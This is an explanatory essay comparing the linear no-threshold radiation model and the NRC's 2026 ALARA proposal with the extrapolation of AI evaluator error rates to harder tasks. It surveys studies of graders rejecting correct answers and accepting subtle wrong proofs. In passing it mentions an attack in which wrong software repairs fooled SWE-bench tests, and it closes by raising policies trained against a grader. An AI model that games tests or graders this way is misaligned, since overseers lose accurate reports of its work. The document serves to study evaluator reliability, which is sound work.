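Grant and colleagues (2017) analysed 105,444 members of the cohort and counted 22,538 solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood) between 1958 and 2009. They attributed 992 to radiation. Among women, the cancer rate rose in a straight line, by 64% per gray. Among men it curved upwards, rising by 20% at 1 Gy but only 1% at 0.1 Gy, half what a straight line would give. The confidence interval on that 1% included zero. With the sexes combined, the trend was still significant among people with doses below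 100 mGy. Ozasa and colleagues (2012) looked for a threshold in the deaths up to 2003. Their best estimate of the threshold was zero, with an upper limit of about 150 mGy. So the data that give LNT its main support fit a straight line fairly well overall, but they can't exclude a threshold at 100 mGy.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose recommendations most national regulators follow, calls this support "considerable, although not decisive". In a passage that the NRC quotes in a proposed rule of July 2026, the ICRP describes solid-cancer risk as proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy, and says that below this dose, chance variation in ordinary cancer rates and small biases increasingly obscure any effect. The 100 mGy figure is therefore only the dose below which researchers can't reliably detect an effect in this study, although critics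 of LNT sometimes treat it as a threshold.

Ordinary cancer is the reason. About 20% of Americans can expect to die of a solid cancer, according to *BEIR VII* (2006), a US National Academies report that the NRC cites for this figure. Suppose a researcher compares an exposed group with an equally large unexposed one, follows everyone until death, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If δ is the added risk as a fraction, each group needs about

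n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / δ² ≈ 2.5 / δ²

people. The 7.85 comes from the significance level and the 80% chance, and 0.2 × 0.8 measures how much a 20% death rate varies by chance. With the linear curve from the table, the sizes are:

| Dose to every exposed person | Added risk | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mSv | 5 points | 1,000 |
| 100 mSv | 0.5 points | 100,000 |
| 10 mSv | 0.05 points | 10 million |
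| 1 mSv | 0.005 points | 1 billion |

Each time the dose falls tenfold, a study needs a hundred times as many people to detect the effect. The groups being compared also have to be alike in every other way. If 30% of smokers and 15% of non-smokers die of cancer (invented but plausible figures), then a group with one percentage point more smokers will have a cancer death rate 0.15 percentage points higher, which is three times the effect of 10 mSv.

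Studies of nuclear workers avoid part of this problem, because workers wear badges that record their doses year by year, and researchers can compare workers with one another instead of with the public. In the largest pooled analysis of this kind, the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), Richardson and colleagues (2023) reported on 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, of whom 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%. When the researchers used only cumulative doses below 100 mGy, the estimated slope roughly doubled and the interval widened.

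A typical career dose in the study was around 20 mGy, and at 52% per gray that adds about 1% to a worker's cancer death rate. An undetected difference in smoking could easily produce an effect that small. The researchers had no smoking records for most workers, so they checked indirectly by leaving out deaths from lung cancer and cancer of the lung's lining, and the association changed only modestly. The badges also don't record medical X-rays, and early badges were less accurate. Even so, INWORKS is evidence against a threshold near 100 mGy, and it gives little evidence that a dose spread over years does much less harm than the same dose in a few seconds. It provides almost no evidence about the risk at 1 mSv. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes the results published so far from INWORKS and from the Million Person Study, a similar American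 project, as supporting a linear association for some cancers even at low doses.

### Why risk might stay linear below the data

Since no study of people can settle the shape at 1 mSv, much of the argument concerns theory. The best-known argument for linearity comes from a 1976 paper by Crump, who later proposed the benchmark dose, with Hoel, Langley and Peto. They started from the fact that people get cancer without the exposure in question. If the exposure adds to a process that is already causing some of those cancers, then nobody starts from zero. Let F(x) be the risk from a total amount x of that process, let b be the amount already present, and let d be the added dose. Then

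added risk = F(b + d) − F(b)

≈ F′(b) × d when d is small

where F′(b) is the slope of the curve at b. As long as the curve is smooth and rising at that point, the added risk is proportional to the added dose. This holds even if F has a threshold, provided the background has already carried people past it.

The argument is strong, but people often read too much into it. It shows that added risk is roughly linear near zero, but it doesn't give the slope. Suppose F(x) = kx² and b = 1, and an experimenter measures the effect at d = 10. The added risk there is k(11² − 1²) = 120k, so a line from that point to zero has a slope of 12k. The true slope near zero is 2k, so the line overstates the risk there sixfold. The argument also requires the exposure to share a mechanism with background cancers. A chemical that causes tumours through a separate mechanism could still have a threshold. This condition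 is easier to accept for radiation, because everyone already receives natural radiation and the kinds of DNA damage it causes also occur without it.

Variation between people is another argument against a population threshold. Suppose each person has a threshold, and let G(d) be the share of people whose threshold is at or below dose d. G is the population's dose-response curve. If a few people have thresholds very close to zero, the population has no threshold even though every individual does. A regulator who must protect everybody therefore can't use the average person's threshold as a limit.

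This doesn't make the curve straight, however. If a population's thresholds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic dose scale, with a median of 100 mSv and about two thirds of people between 33 and 300 mSv, then about 1.8% of people are past their threshold at 10 mSv and about 1.4 in 100,000 at 1 mSv. A straight line through 50% at 100 mSv would predict 5% and 0.5%. The population has no strict threshold, but its risk at 1 mSv is about 1/360 of what the line predicts. Varied thresholds produce a straight line only if a fair number of people are just short of theirs. Background exposure could put them there, as in Crump and colleagues' argument.

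The same arithmetic applies to evaluators. The false acceptance rate of the proof grader in the earlier example rose smoothly to 6.2% at level 5. The rate would also be 6.2% if the grader accepted 2% of wrong proofs on most topics and every wrong proof on the remaining 4% or so. The average can rise smoothly even if the grader fails abruptly on each topic, because the failures can start at different levels. The developer should therefore check errors topic by topic before extrapolating the average to harder tasks.

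### DNA repair and adaptive response

Critics of LNT object that both arguments leave out how cells respond to damage. Cells repair broken DNA, and those that can't repair it often stop dividing or die. But repair by itself doesn't create a threshold. If cells repair 99% of the damage at every dose, the remaining 1% is still proportional to dose, so the line stays straight with a hundredth of the slope. The curve bends only if cells repair a larger share at lower doses, and a true threshold requires that all damage be repaired or removed at doses below it.

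Some experiments suggest that cells respond differently at low doses. In 1984 Olivieri, Bodycote and Wolff gave human white blood cells a small dose of radiation before a large one and found fewer chromosome breaks than in cells given only the large dose, an effect known as the adaptive response. Rothkamm and Löbrich (2003) found that cultured human cells left double-strand breaks unrepaired for days after doses of about 1 mGy, but repaired breaks efficiently after larger doses. When the researchers let the cells divide, the damage fell to the level found in unexposed cells, apparently because the damaged cells were eliminated. This can be read as a failure of repair at low doses or as an effective way of removing damaged cells.

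Defenders of LNT answer with the physics of single tracks. At around 1 mGy of gamma rays, about one track crosses each cell nucleus on average. Below that, a lower dose means fewer cells hit, with the same damage to each, so a tenth of the dose should produce about a tenth of the harm. They also note that the adaptive response fades with time and varies between donors, and that protection against a later large dose doesn't show that the small dose was harmless. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC quotes a 2012 staff paper saying that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses or if a single track could do no harm, both of which the staff thought unlikely.

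Two expert reports published within about a year of each other disagreed about the linear no-threshold model (LNT). In 2005 the French Academies of Sciences and Medicine concluded that cells defend themselves more effectively at low doses, and that LNT was unsuitable for estimating risks below 100 mSv, especially below 10 mSv. They accepted that it could be a convenient tool for setting rules above 10 mSv. *BEIR VII* found the evidence consistent with LNT. Its committee estimated that a dose of 100 mSv would cause cancer in about one person in 100, while 42 of the same 100 would develop cancer from other causes. The committee divided the slope from the atomic bomb survivor data by 1.5, to allow for the smaller effect per unit of dose when doses are low or delivered slowly.

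The committees had much the same studies, but the French academies gave more weight to cell experiments, while the American committee gave more to data on atomic-bomb survivors and the physics of single radiation tracks. Evidence since then has favoured the American position between 10 and 100 mSv. The NRC cites a 2020 review of low-dose studies which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv). A threshold below 10 mSv is still possible, and that is the range where the French academies' doubts were greatest and where nearly all public exposure lies.

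### The NRC keeps the line, 1991 to 2021

Some effects of radiation, such as burns, have thresholds that researchers can observe, and a regulator can set a limit safely below them. For cancer and genetic damage, the NRC wrote in its 1991 radiation rule that it was generally impossible to determine whether very low doses caused any increase. It would therefore assume a straight line unless there was "convincing evidence that there is a dose threshold" or that low doses are beneficial. The NRC also used the line to set the worker limit, so that the risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would be about the same as the risk of death on the job in other industries.

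In three petitions in February 2015, Carol Marcus, Mark Miller, and Mohan Doss with several colleagues asked the NRC to abandon the model. They argued that low doses were harmless and perhaps good for people. They wanted the NRC to allow workers up to 100 mSv a year if the dose was spread out, to give the public the same limit as workers, and to drop the stricter limits for children and pregnant women. They also wanted it to drop ALARA, the rule that licensees must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when doses are already under the limit.

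The NRC turned the petitioners down in 2021, after six years. It acknowledged that some studies supported them but found no convincing evidence of a threshold, and noted that the ICRP, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the US National Academy of Sciences and the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP) all backed continued use of LNT. It added that it uses the model as a basis for rules it can apply to everyone from power stations to hospital departments, not to measure how dangerous low doses are.

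### The 2026 proposal and the missing stopping point

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025 to speed up nuclear construction, directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. The order said that they "lack sound scientific basis" (Zhang, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, 2026) and that they forced plants to protect people against radiation below natural levels. It also directed the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which no further precaution would be necessary.

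The NRC published its proposed rule on 15 July 2026 and largely kept its existing position on the science. It rejected a "go/no-go" system of determinate limits for cancer because no scientific consensus supports a threshold. It acknowledged that DNA repair and adaptive responses complicate a linear extrapolation, but it found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative model" and called the linear model the most appropriate one available. The proposed rule keeps the basic dose limits for workers and the public the same.

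The NRC does, however, drop ALARA. It says licensees and inspectors have applied the principle "without a reasonable stopping point". If every dose carries some risk, one can always ask for another shield, another hour of planning or another survey, and the NRC says that available measures have come to seem compulsory, whatever they cost and however little they achieve. It adds that companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that their benchmarks are generally far higher than its own.

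The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions begin at stated doses. Examples include radiation training for workers who may receive more than 1 mSv (0.1 rem) a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. Below the dose limits, a licensee could decline a further measure by showing that it costs too much. Zhang reports that the proposal's example of a reasonable ceiling is $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one person spared one rem, or ten people spared a tenth of a rem each). A $100,000 shield that spared each of 20 workers 0.05 rem would avoid only one person-rem in total, so the licensee could leave it out.

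The $5,200 figure still depends on LNT, because without the linear model nobody could calculate the deaths avoided at doses of 0.05 rem. At 5 deaths per 100 sieverts, one person-rem carries a 0.0005 risk of death, so the ceiling works out to about $10 million per death avoided.

One answer from critics is that ALARA already had a stopping point in the word "reasonably". The NRC explained in 2021 that a licensee complies by taking reasonable measures and need not reach an absolute minimum, and it says in the proposal that this is still true. As written, ALARA wouldn't require the $100,000 shield either. The NRC replies that clarifying the principle would not change how people apply it, but the proposal supports this claim about behaviour more with the agency's experience than with data.

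Others doubt that the replacement is any clearer. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University who belongs to the ICRP, supports a graded approach but told Nuclear News that some of the changes might be "just a different type of subjectivity". A group of State Attorneys General (2026) called the graded approach "nebulous". Chanese Forté of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that rules should follow scientific evidence rather than the wishes of the executive branch or companies that stand to profit. Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), a group critical of nuclear power, argued that the existing standards were already too weak. But the think tank AFPI supported the change because it would keep the dose limits and remove an open-ended obligation.

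The strongest criticism follows from LNT, the model that the NRC has kept. Under LNT, even a dose within the limit carries some risk. A worker who received the full 50 mSv every year for 20 years would accumulate 1 Sv, which on the linear curve in the table adds about 5 percentage points to the risk of dying from cancer. The limit is tolerable partly because most workers receive far less, and ALARA has been one reason for that. Martinez raised a related objection to another part of the proposal, which would let a worker receive up to twice the annual limit in a year if the five-year average stays below the limit. She didn't see how the NRC could extend the annual limit without considering lifetime dose. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was only removing ambiguity and was not changing the standards for exposure (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators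 seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

The NRC expects the proposal to save the whole industry $9.53 million a year, a small amount for such a large dispute. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who thinks the proposal is broadly consistent with the science, told Nuclear News that the savings could easily disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses. He also noted that the NRC had failed to acknowledge key studies supporting LNT.

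The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. The executive order required final rules within 18 months (NRC, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*), or by 23 November 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nuclear policy group, tracks the schedule in its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In early July the tracker listed the final version for 31 December, and by 1 September that date had moved to 17 February 2027.

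### Keeping a model for limits while restricting its use

The NRC and its critics disagree about where precautions should stop, but both accept that a regulator can base limits on LNT without treating its output at very low doses as a measurement. The ICRP drew the same distinction in 2007, when it kept LNT for setting limits but advised against using it to predict deaths from tiny doses to large populations. If 300 million people each receive 0.01 mSv, the linear model predicts 150 deaths. Nobody could check that number, and the data are also compatible with no deaths. The NCRP once classed 0.01 mSv a year as negligible, and NCRP (2025) offered to review that classification for the NRC. Such a floor would have given ALARA a stopping point without abolishing it.

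A regulator can find this distinction hard to keep to. In 2021 the NRC said it doesn't use LNT to assess actual low-dose risk. Yet the 2026 proposal would raise the constraint on radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, and Nuclear News reports the NRC's estimate that this would raise the risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people. The agency needed a number to justify the change and could get one only from LNT, which gives these same figures: 70 years at 0.25 mSv is 17.5 mSv, and at 5% per sievert the risk is 0.0875 per 100.

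A developer can use an extrapolated error curve in the same restricted way. The proof grader's developer might extend its curve to decide that mathematicians should spot-check accepted proofs at levels 4 and 5 and read every one from level 6 up, much as the NRC attaches precautions to stated doses. The developer should not tell customers that the grader will accept, say, 15% of wrong proofs at level 8, because nobody has tested it at that level.

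But for an AI evaluator the restriction has to work in the opposite direction, with more checks the further a task is from the tested range. The NRC can relax precautions at the low-dose end of its curve because the risk there is small whichever candidate shape is right. Even on the straight line, a single dose of 0.25 mSv adds a risk of about one in 80,000. For an evaluator, the tasks furthest from the tested range are the hardest ones, where its error rate may be highest.

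## How evaluators perform on tasks harder than those they were trained on

To measure how an evaluator's errors change with difficulty, researchers use tasks that people or models find hard but whose correct answers are known. They hide those answers from the evaluator and count its mistakes. These experiments can't cover tasks that nobody can grade, but they show which errors grow with difficulty and roughly how fast. Except where noted, the model that wrote the answers being evaluated had not been trained against the evaluator.

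### Harder problems and rejected correct answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and logical reasoning. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model first answered every problem 64 times. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the share of correct attempts, averaged over the models, and sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. Each model then judged up to eight of every model's answers to each problem, half of them wrong where possible, without seeing the reference answer.

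The evaluators rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder, in every subject and every model family. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report a false rejection rate of 0.6% in the easiest group of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. The false acceptance rate showed no clear trend with difficulty.

According to Zhou and colleagues, this happens because an evaluator often solves the problem itself and compares its result with the answer it is judging. On a hard problem its own result is often wrong, so it rejects a correct answer. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the evaluator's written reasoning contained such a mistake.

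A simple model shows why this habit affects the two error rates so differently. Suppose an evaluator solves the problem correctly with probability s, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Let m be the chance that its own result, when wrong, matches the writer's wrong answer. Then

false rejection rate = 1 − s

false acceptance rate = (1 − s) × m

An open-ended mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so m, the chance that a wrong answer matches the evaluator's own wrong answer, might be 0.05. If s, the evaluator's chance of solving the problem, falls from 0.9 to 0.3 as problems get harder, the false rejection rate rises from 10% to 70%, while the false acceptance rate rises only from 0.5% to 3.5%. On a question with three options, two wrong answers chosen at random match half the time, so m is 0.5 and the false acceptance rate at s = 0.3 is 35%. At s = 0 the evaluator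 would reject every correct answer and accept half of the wrong ones, which is worse than tossing a coin. Zhou and colleagues found evaluators doing worse than chance on hard logic problems, and they attribute it to these matches between wrong answers.

Real evaluators do more than match answers, and most of the false rejections had no detected mistake of this kind. The model still suggests two conditions under which a developer can expect hard tasks to produce mainly false rejections. The tasks must have answers that an evaluator can compare, and the evaluator and the writer must tend to make different mistakes.

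Zhou and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out long working before they give a verdict. Like the other models, both rejected more correct answers on harder problems, but they also accepted more wrong ones, in all three subjects. The researchers put this result in an appendix because they were mainly interested in faster evaluators. It may matter more than the main finding to someone approving a grader today, since several of the strongest proof graders are reasoning models.

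A steady false acceptance rate can also coexist with a sharp fall in the quality of accepted answers. If a writer gets a share p of its answers right, and the evaluator has false acceptance rate A and false rejection rate R, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)A / [(1 − p)A + p(1 − R)]

Suppose an evaluator accepts 5% of wrong answers on both easy and hard problems. On easy problems, where 80% of answers are correct and the evaluator rejects 1% of those, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. On hard problems, where 10% of answers are correct and the evaluator rejects 49% of those, 47% of accepted answers are wrong. The share rises because the evaluator sees far more wrong answers and rejects about half of the correct ones. A developer who reports only the false acceptance rate would miss this increase, since that rate stays at 5%.

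### Mistakes by stronger writers

The strength of the answer-writer affected false acceptances much more clearly than difficulty did. In mathematics, the evaluator Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the writers on problems that every writer had got wrong at least once, so a different mix of problems can't explain the gap.

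Gupta and Joshi cite the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 while discussing how well an evaluator performs as a policy changes during training. The original experiment compared separate models instead of following one policy through training, so it measures only the effect of writer strength.

The likely reason is that strong models make fewer obvious mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to look for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers in wrong solutions, and found fewer of these flaws in solutions from stronger models. A strong model might overlook one case early in a problem and then reason correctly from there, so nothing in the later steps would alert the evaluator.

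Some of the gap may have other causes. Both Qwen models come from the same company, and *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that resemblance between writer and evaluator matters. Across 37 models and nine kinds of task, the best problem solvers were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. In the formula above, models trained in similar ways have a higher m. But Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and in Zhou and colleagues' data stronger writers fooled nearly all the evaluators, including those from other companies.

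Faulty answer keys could also exaggerate the gap. If the key is wrong, a strong writer's correct answer counts as a mistake, and an evaluator that accepts it appears to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were in fact correct. If the same share applied here, and the evaluator had accepted all of those answers, correcting the key would lower its false acceptance rate only from 83% to (83 − 16.4) / (100 − 16.4), or about 80%.

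Using a stronger evaluator doesn't always help. On one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they were almost equally good at judging answers. Both had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) of around 0.7, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Similarly, GPT-4o was only slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter model as an evaluator when the model writing the answers was strong or the problems were very hard.

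Late-2026 models are far stronger than any of these models, so the percentages are out of date. The effect of writer strength is more likely to last, because developers improve both writers and evaluators. An evaluator that passed its tests last year may now be grading a model whose mistakes are much harder to spot, even if the tasks haven't changed.

### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

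The evaluators in these two studies were general-purpose models not trained specifically to grade. Earlier experiments tested whether training on easy tasks, where people can supply reliable labels, is enough for harder ones.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems sorted into five difficulty levels. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions at levels 4 and 5. A language model wrote many solutions to each test problem. The researchers then compared a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, with a weighted vote, in which solutions count for more if the reward model scores them higher. The weighted vote did better, and by a larger margin on the hard levels than on the easy ones. In the best case, selecting from 1,024 solutions with a reward model gave 52.5% correct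 on the whole test, compared with 46.0% for a majority vote among 256 solutions from a model of the same size.

This is good evidence that a reward model can be useful beyond the difficulty levels it was trained on. It is much weaker evidence of how often the reward model is wrong, because Sun and colleagues judged it mainly by the accuracy of the final answers. A reward model can give high scores to many wrong solutions and still improve a vote, as long as it scores correct ones somewhat higher on average.

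Sun and colleagues also used the reward model's scores to train a policy, with weaker results on hard problems. Accuracy at levels 4 and 5 rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, a gain of about seven problems out of roughly 260. Training only on easy problems, with rewards for correct final answers instead of the reward model's scores, reached 14.1%. In a run with a different training method and data, adding hard problems that only the reward model could score lowered accuracy on the hard levels from 16.0% to 10.7%.

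A repeat of the selection experiment used programming problems and a reward model trained only on introductory ones. The table shows the share of test cases the chosen program passed when a 34-billion-parameter model wrote one, four or 16 programs per problem.

| Problem type | 1 program | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 28.5% | 36.3% | 45.9% |
| Interview | 14.5% | 21.3% | 25.8% |
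| Competition | 4.4% | 10.5% | 10.0% |

On competition problems, the last 12 programs did not improve the reward model's results. The model may no longer have been able to recognise the better programs, but there were only 100 competition problems. With a smaller writer and reward model, the score also kept rising, from 8.1% to 11.3%.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied models that answer questions instead of grading answers. They gave one copy of a model easy examples to learn from, gave another copy hard examples, and tested both on hard questions. Their measure was

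supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

where each term is accuracy on hard questions after learning from easy examples, from no examples, or from hard ones. If a model gets 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, it has recovered 80% of the gap. Across four sets of questions and several definitions of difficulty, the models usually recovered between 70% and 100%.

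Recovering 100% means that training on easy examples improved the model as much as training on hard ones would have. Such a model can still do worse on hard questions than on easy ones, and accuracy did fall as questions got harder under every definition of difficulty that Hase and colleagues used. The recovery also shrank when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college-level science and mathematics, a model recovered 74% of the gap after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

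Hase and colleagues think that easy examples work because they draw out knowledge the model already has from its original training. If so, a reward model trained on easy mathematics extrapolates less than it seems to. Its labels cover only levels 1 to 3, but the underlying model was also trained on text about harder mathematics. Its grading would then start to fail where that knowledge runs out, a point that nobody can find from the labels. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific ones.

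*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues, varied the supervisor instead of the task. A weak model, standing in for a person supervising a more capable AI system, labelled examples, and a stronger model trained on those labels, including the mistakes. The researchers then measured how far the stronger model surpassed the weak one, as a share of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

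Hase and colleagues object to using the weak model as the baseline. Suppose the weak model scores 50%, and the strong model scores 65% without training and 75% after training on correct labels. If the strong model still scores 65% after training on the weak model's labels, it counts as having recovered 15 of the 25 points, or 60% of the gap, even though those labels didn't improve its score. The objection is a good one wherever the strong model is already competent without training, as Hase and colleagues found it to be in their experiments.

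*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model can outperform its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. It also finds that the strong model's performance depends heavily on the quality of the weak model, and that too much training makes the strong model copy its teacher's mistakes. A developer who trains an evaluator on doubtful labels for hard tasks should therefore not expect more training to correct for those labels.

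### Failures on proofs and programs

An evaluator has to find the faulty step in a proof because it can't just solve the problem and compare final answers. Nearly all the tasks in the early experiments had short answers or could be run as code, and researchers have tested graders on full proofs only more recently.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on proofs from 14 models. The correlation between their average grades for each model was 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, and 0.87 on a larger pool of models. These high correlations show that the grader ranks models much as people do, but they reveal little about its errors on individual proofs. A grader that gave every proof one point too many would still have a correlation of 1 with the experts. The paper reports that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical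 errors and marked down correct but unconventional solutions.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined individual grades. Its grader, built on OpenAI's o3, scored at least 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. It misgraded 28.9% of o3's own solutions, compared with 23.3% or less of those from other sources. When a proof rested on a false general claim, the grader often treated the problem as a missing justification and gave partial credit, even though the false claim invalidated the whole proof.

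Graders also differ in the kind of errors they make. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of advanced proofs, GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected 17 valid ones. It made about 30% more errors in total, but more than twice as many false acceptances, which are the dangerous kind. Hard tasks therefore don't always lead graders to err mainly by rejecting valid work.

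An evaluator can also report nearly the same overall accuracy as human experts while disagreeing with them about individual answers. *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory test, reports that on one group of problems a language-model judge put GPT-5's accuracy at 82% and human experts put it at 81%. GPT-5 was the only model for which the two converged. On some topics the judge and the experts also disagreed about what was wrong with an answer, and the researchers suspect that the judge misses subtle errors in definitions in long proofs.

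A reference solution makes the grader's work much easier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used 1,000 olympiad proofs with expert grades and found that even a fairly weak judge was adequate for pass-or-fail grading when it had a correct solution to compare with. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) chose problems with known final answers for a similar reason, and their inexpensive filter reached 93.5% accuracy on 200 solutions. Unsolved research problems have no reference solutions, so a developer who tests a grader with reference solutions and then uses it on these problems has changed the task as well as the difficulty.

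Program tests don't depend on a model's ability to follow an argument, but they can miss errors in realistic work. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs with tests, in which a single attempt produced a wrong repair that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks. The attacker was trying to fool the tests, so an ordinary programmer's mistakes would slip through less often. The result also doesn't show whether harder repairs have worse tests. Their survey compares difficulty levels more directly for language models that check answers. On hard items, accuracy fell by about 20 points for general models and about 8 for the best systems.

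A useful test of a grader would combine hard tasks with answers from strong models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) does this, taking open-ended questions from very recent mathematical olympiads and answers from leading models. Its annotators also mark a step wrong if it follows from an earlier mistake, so a grader gets no credit for approving valid reasoning that relies on an error.

### Sharp limits behind a smooth average

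The evidence doesn't support a single pattern for how errors change with difficulty. False rejections rose steadily across Zhou and colleagues' four groups of problems. False acceptances rose with difficulty for the two reasoning models but showed no consistent trend for the other models. No experiment found a level of difficulty below which evaluators in general were safe and above which they failed. But four groups are too few to distinguish a gradual change from a threshold within one group. Averages can also hide a threshold, as in the earlier example of a grader that failed abruptly on some topics.

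Suppose a grader catches every mistake in proofs of up to 100 steps and accepts every wrong proof that is longer. Its limit could hardly be sharper. Now suppose that wrong proofs average 40 steps at level 1 and 10 more at each level after that, and that their lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 steps. The false acceptance rate at each level is the share of wrong proofs longer than 100 steps:

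| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% |

The average rises smoothly because each level mixes short proofs with long ones. A developer who plotted the same errors against length would see them jump from zero to 100% at 100 steps. This plot would be far more useful than the smooth curve, because the developer could send every longer proof to a mathematician, whatever its level. Besides checking errors topic by topic, a developer should plot them against properties of individual items, such as length, the number of cases or the theorems used. If none of these plots shows a jump, the grader may still have a sharp limit in something nobody has measured.

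### When a straight line stops being cautious

In the example above, the curve bends upwards through the levels that a developer would probably test. The proof grader's measured rates from the earlier example also bend upwards. A straight line through two points on a curve like this is too high between the points and too low outside them.

The proof needs only the definition of an upward bend. Let f(x) be the error rate at level x, and let a and b be two measured levels, with a below b. The line through the two points is

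L(x) = f(a) + [f(b) − f(a)] × (x − a)/(b − a)

A curve bends upwards (mathematicians call it convex) if, for any two points on it, the curve between them never rises above the straight line joining them. So between a and b,

f(x) ≤ L(x)

For a level x beyond b, apply the same definition to the points at a and x. Now b lies between them, so f(b) can't be above the line joining those two points:

f(b) ≤ f(a) + [f(x) − f(a)] × (b − a)/(x − a)

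Solving for f(x) gives

f(x) ≥ f(a) + [f(b) − f(a)] × (x − a)/(b − a) = L(x)

The true error rate beyond b is therefore at least as high as the line predicts, and strictly higher if the curve really bends.

The proof grader accepted 2.0% of wrong proofs at level 1 and 6.2% at level 5, so a straight line through those two points rises by 1.05 percentage points per level. The curve fitted earlier was 2 + 0.2625(x − 1)² percent, where x is the level.

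| Level | Straight line | Fitted curve | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 9.4% | 14.9% | no data |

At level 3, the line overstates the error rate, which is the safe direction. At level 8, where the developer wants to use the grader, the line predicts 94 acceptances per 1,000 wrong proofs and the curve predicts 149. The curve minus the line is 0.2625(x − 1)(x − 5) percentage points at level x, which grows to nearly 12 points at level 10. A steeper line through the observed rates at levels 4 and 5 predicts 12.8% at level 8, which is closer to the curve but still below it.

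Nobody knows whether the fitted curve is right at level 8. The argument shows only that if the error rate keeps bending upwards, a straight line through any two points on the curve will underestimate the error rate at levels harder than both.

In toxicology, EPA's line joins the starting point to zero added risk at zero dose, and the doses that people encounter lie between those two points. If the true curve bends upwards, the line overstates the risk at those doses, so an agency can adopt it as a cautious choice without knowing the curve's exact shape. When a developer uses the same formula to extend a line past level 5, the estimate is no longer cautious in this way.

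Both conclusions reverse if the curve bends downwards, as it can when high doses of a chemical exceed the capacity of the enzyme that makes it harmful. EPA's line would then understate the risk at low doses. An evaluator's error rate can't go above 100%, so a rising curve has to flatten eventually, but it may flatten too late for the line to predict accurately. In the example with the 100-step limit, the curve stops bending upwards at level 7, but a line through levels 1 and 5 predicts only 28% at level 8, where the true rate is 69%.

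The prediction also depends on how the levels are numbered. The alternative numbering in the earlier example makes the proof grader's fitted curve straight. With that numbering, level 8 becomes 49 and the line predicts 14.9% instead of 9.4%.

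## What changes when a policy is trained against the evaluator

Selection and training change which answers the proof grader receives. A developer could choose a good difficulty scale, fit the right curve and still underestimate how often the grader will err, because the wrong proofs in the test came from a model that had never trained against it.

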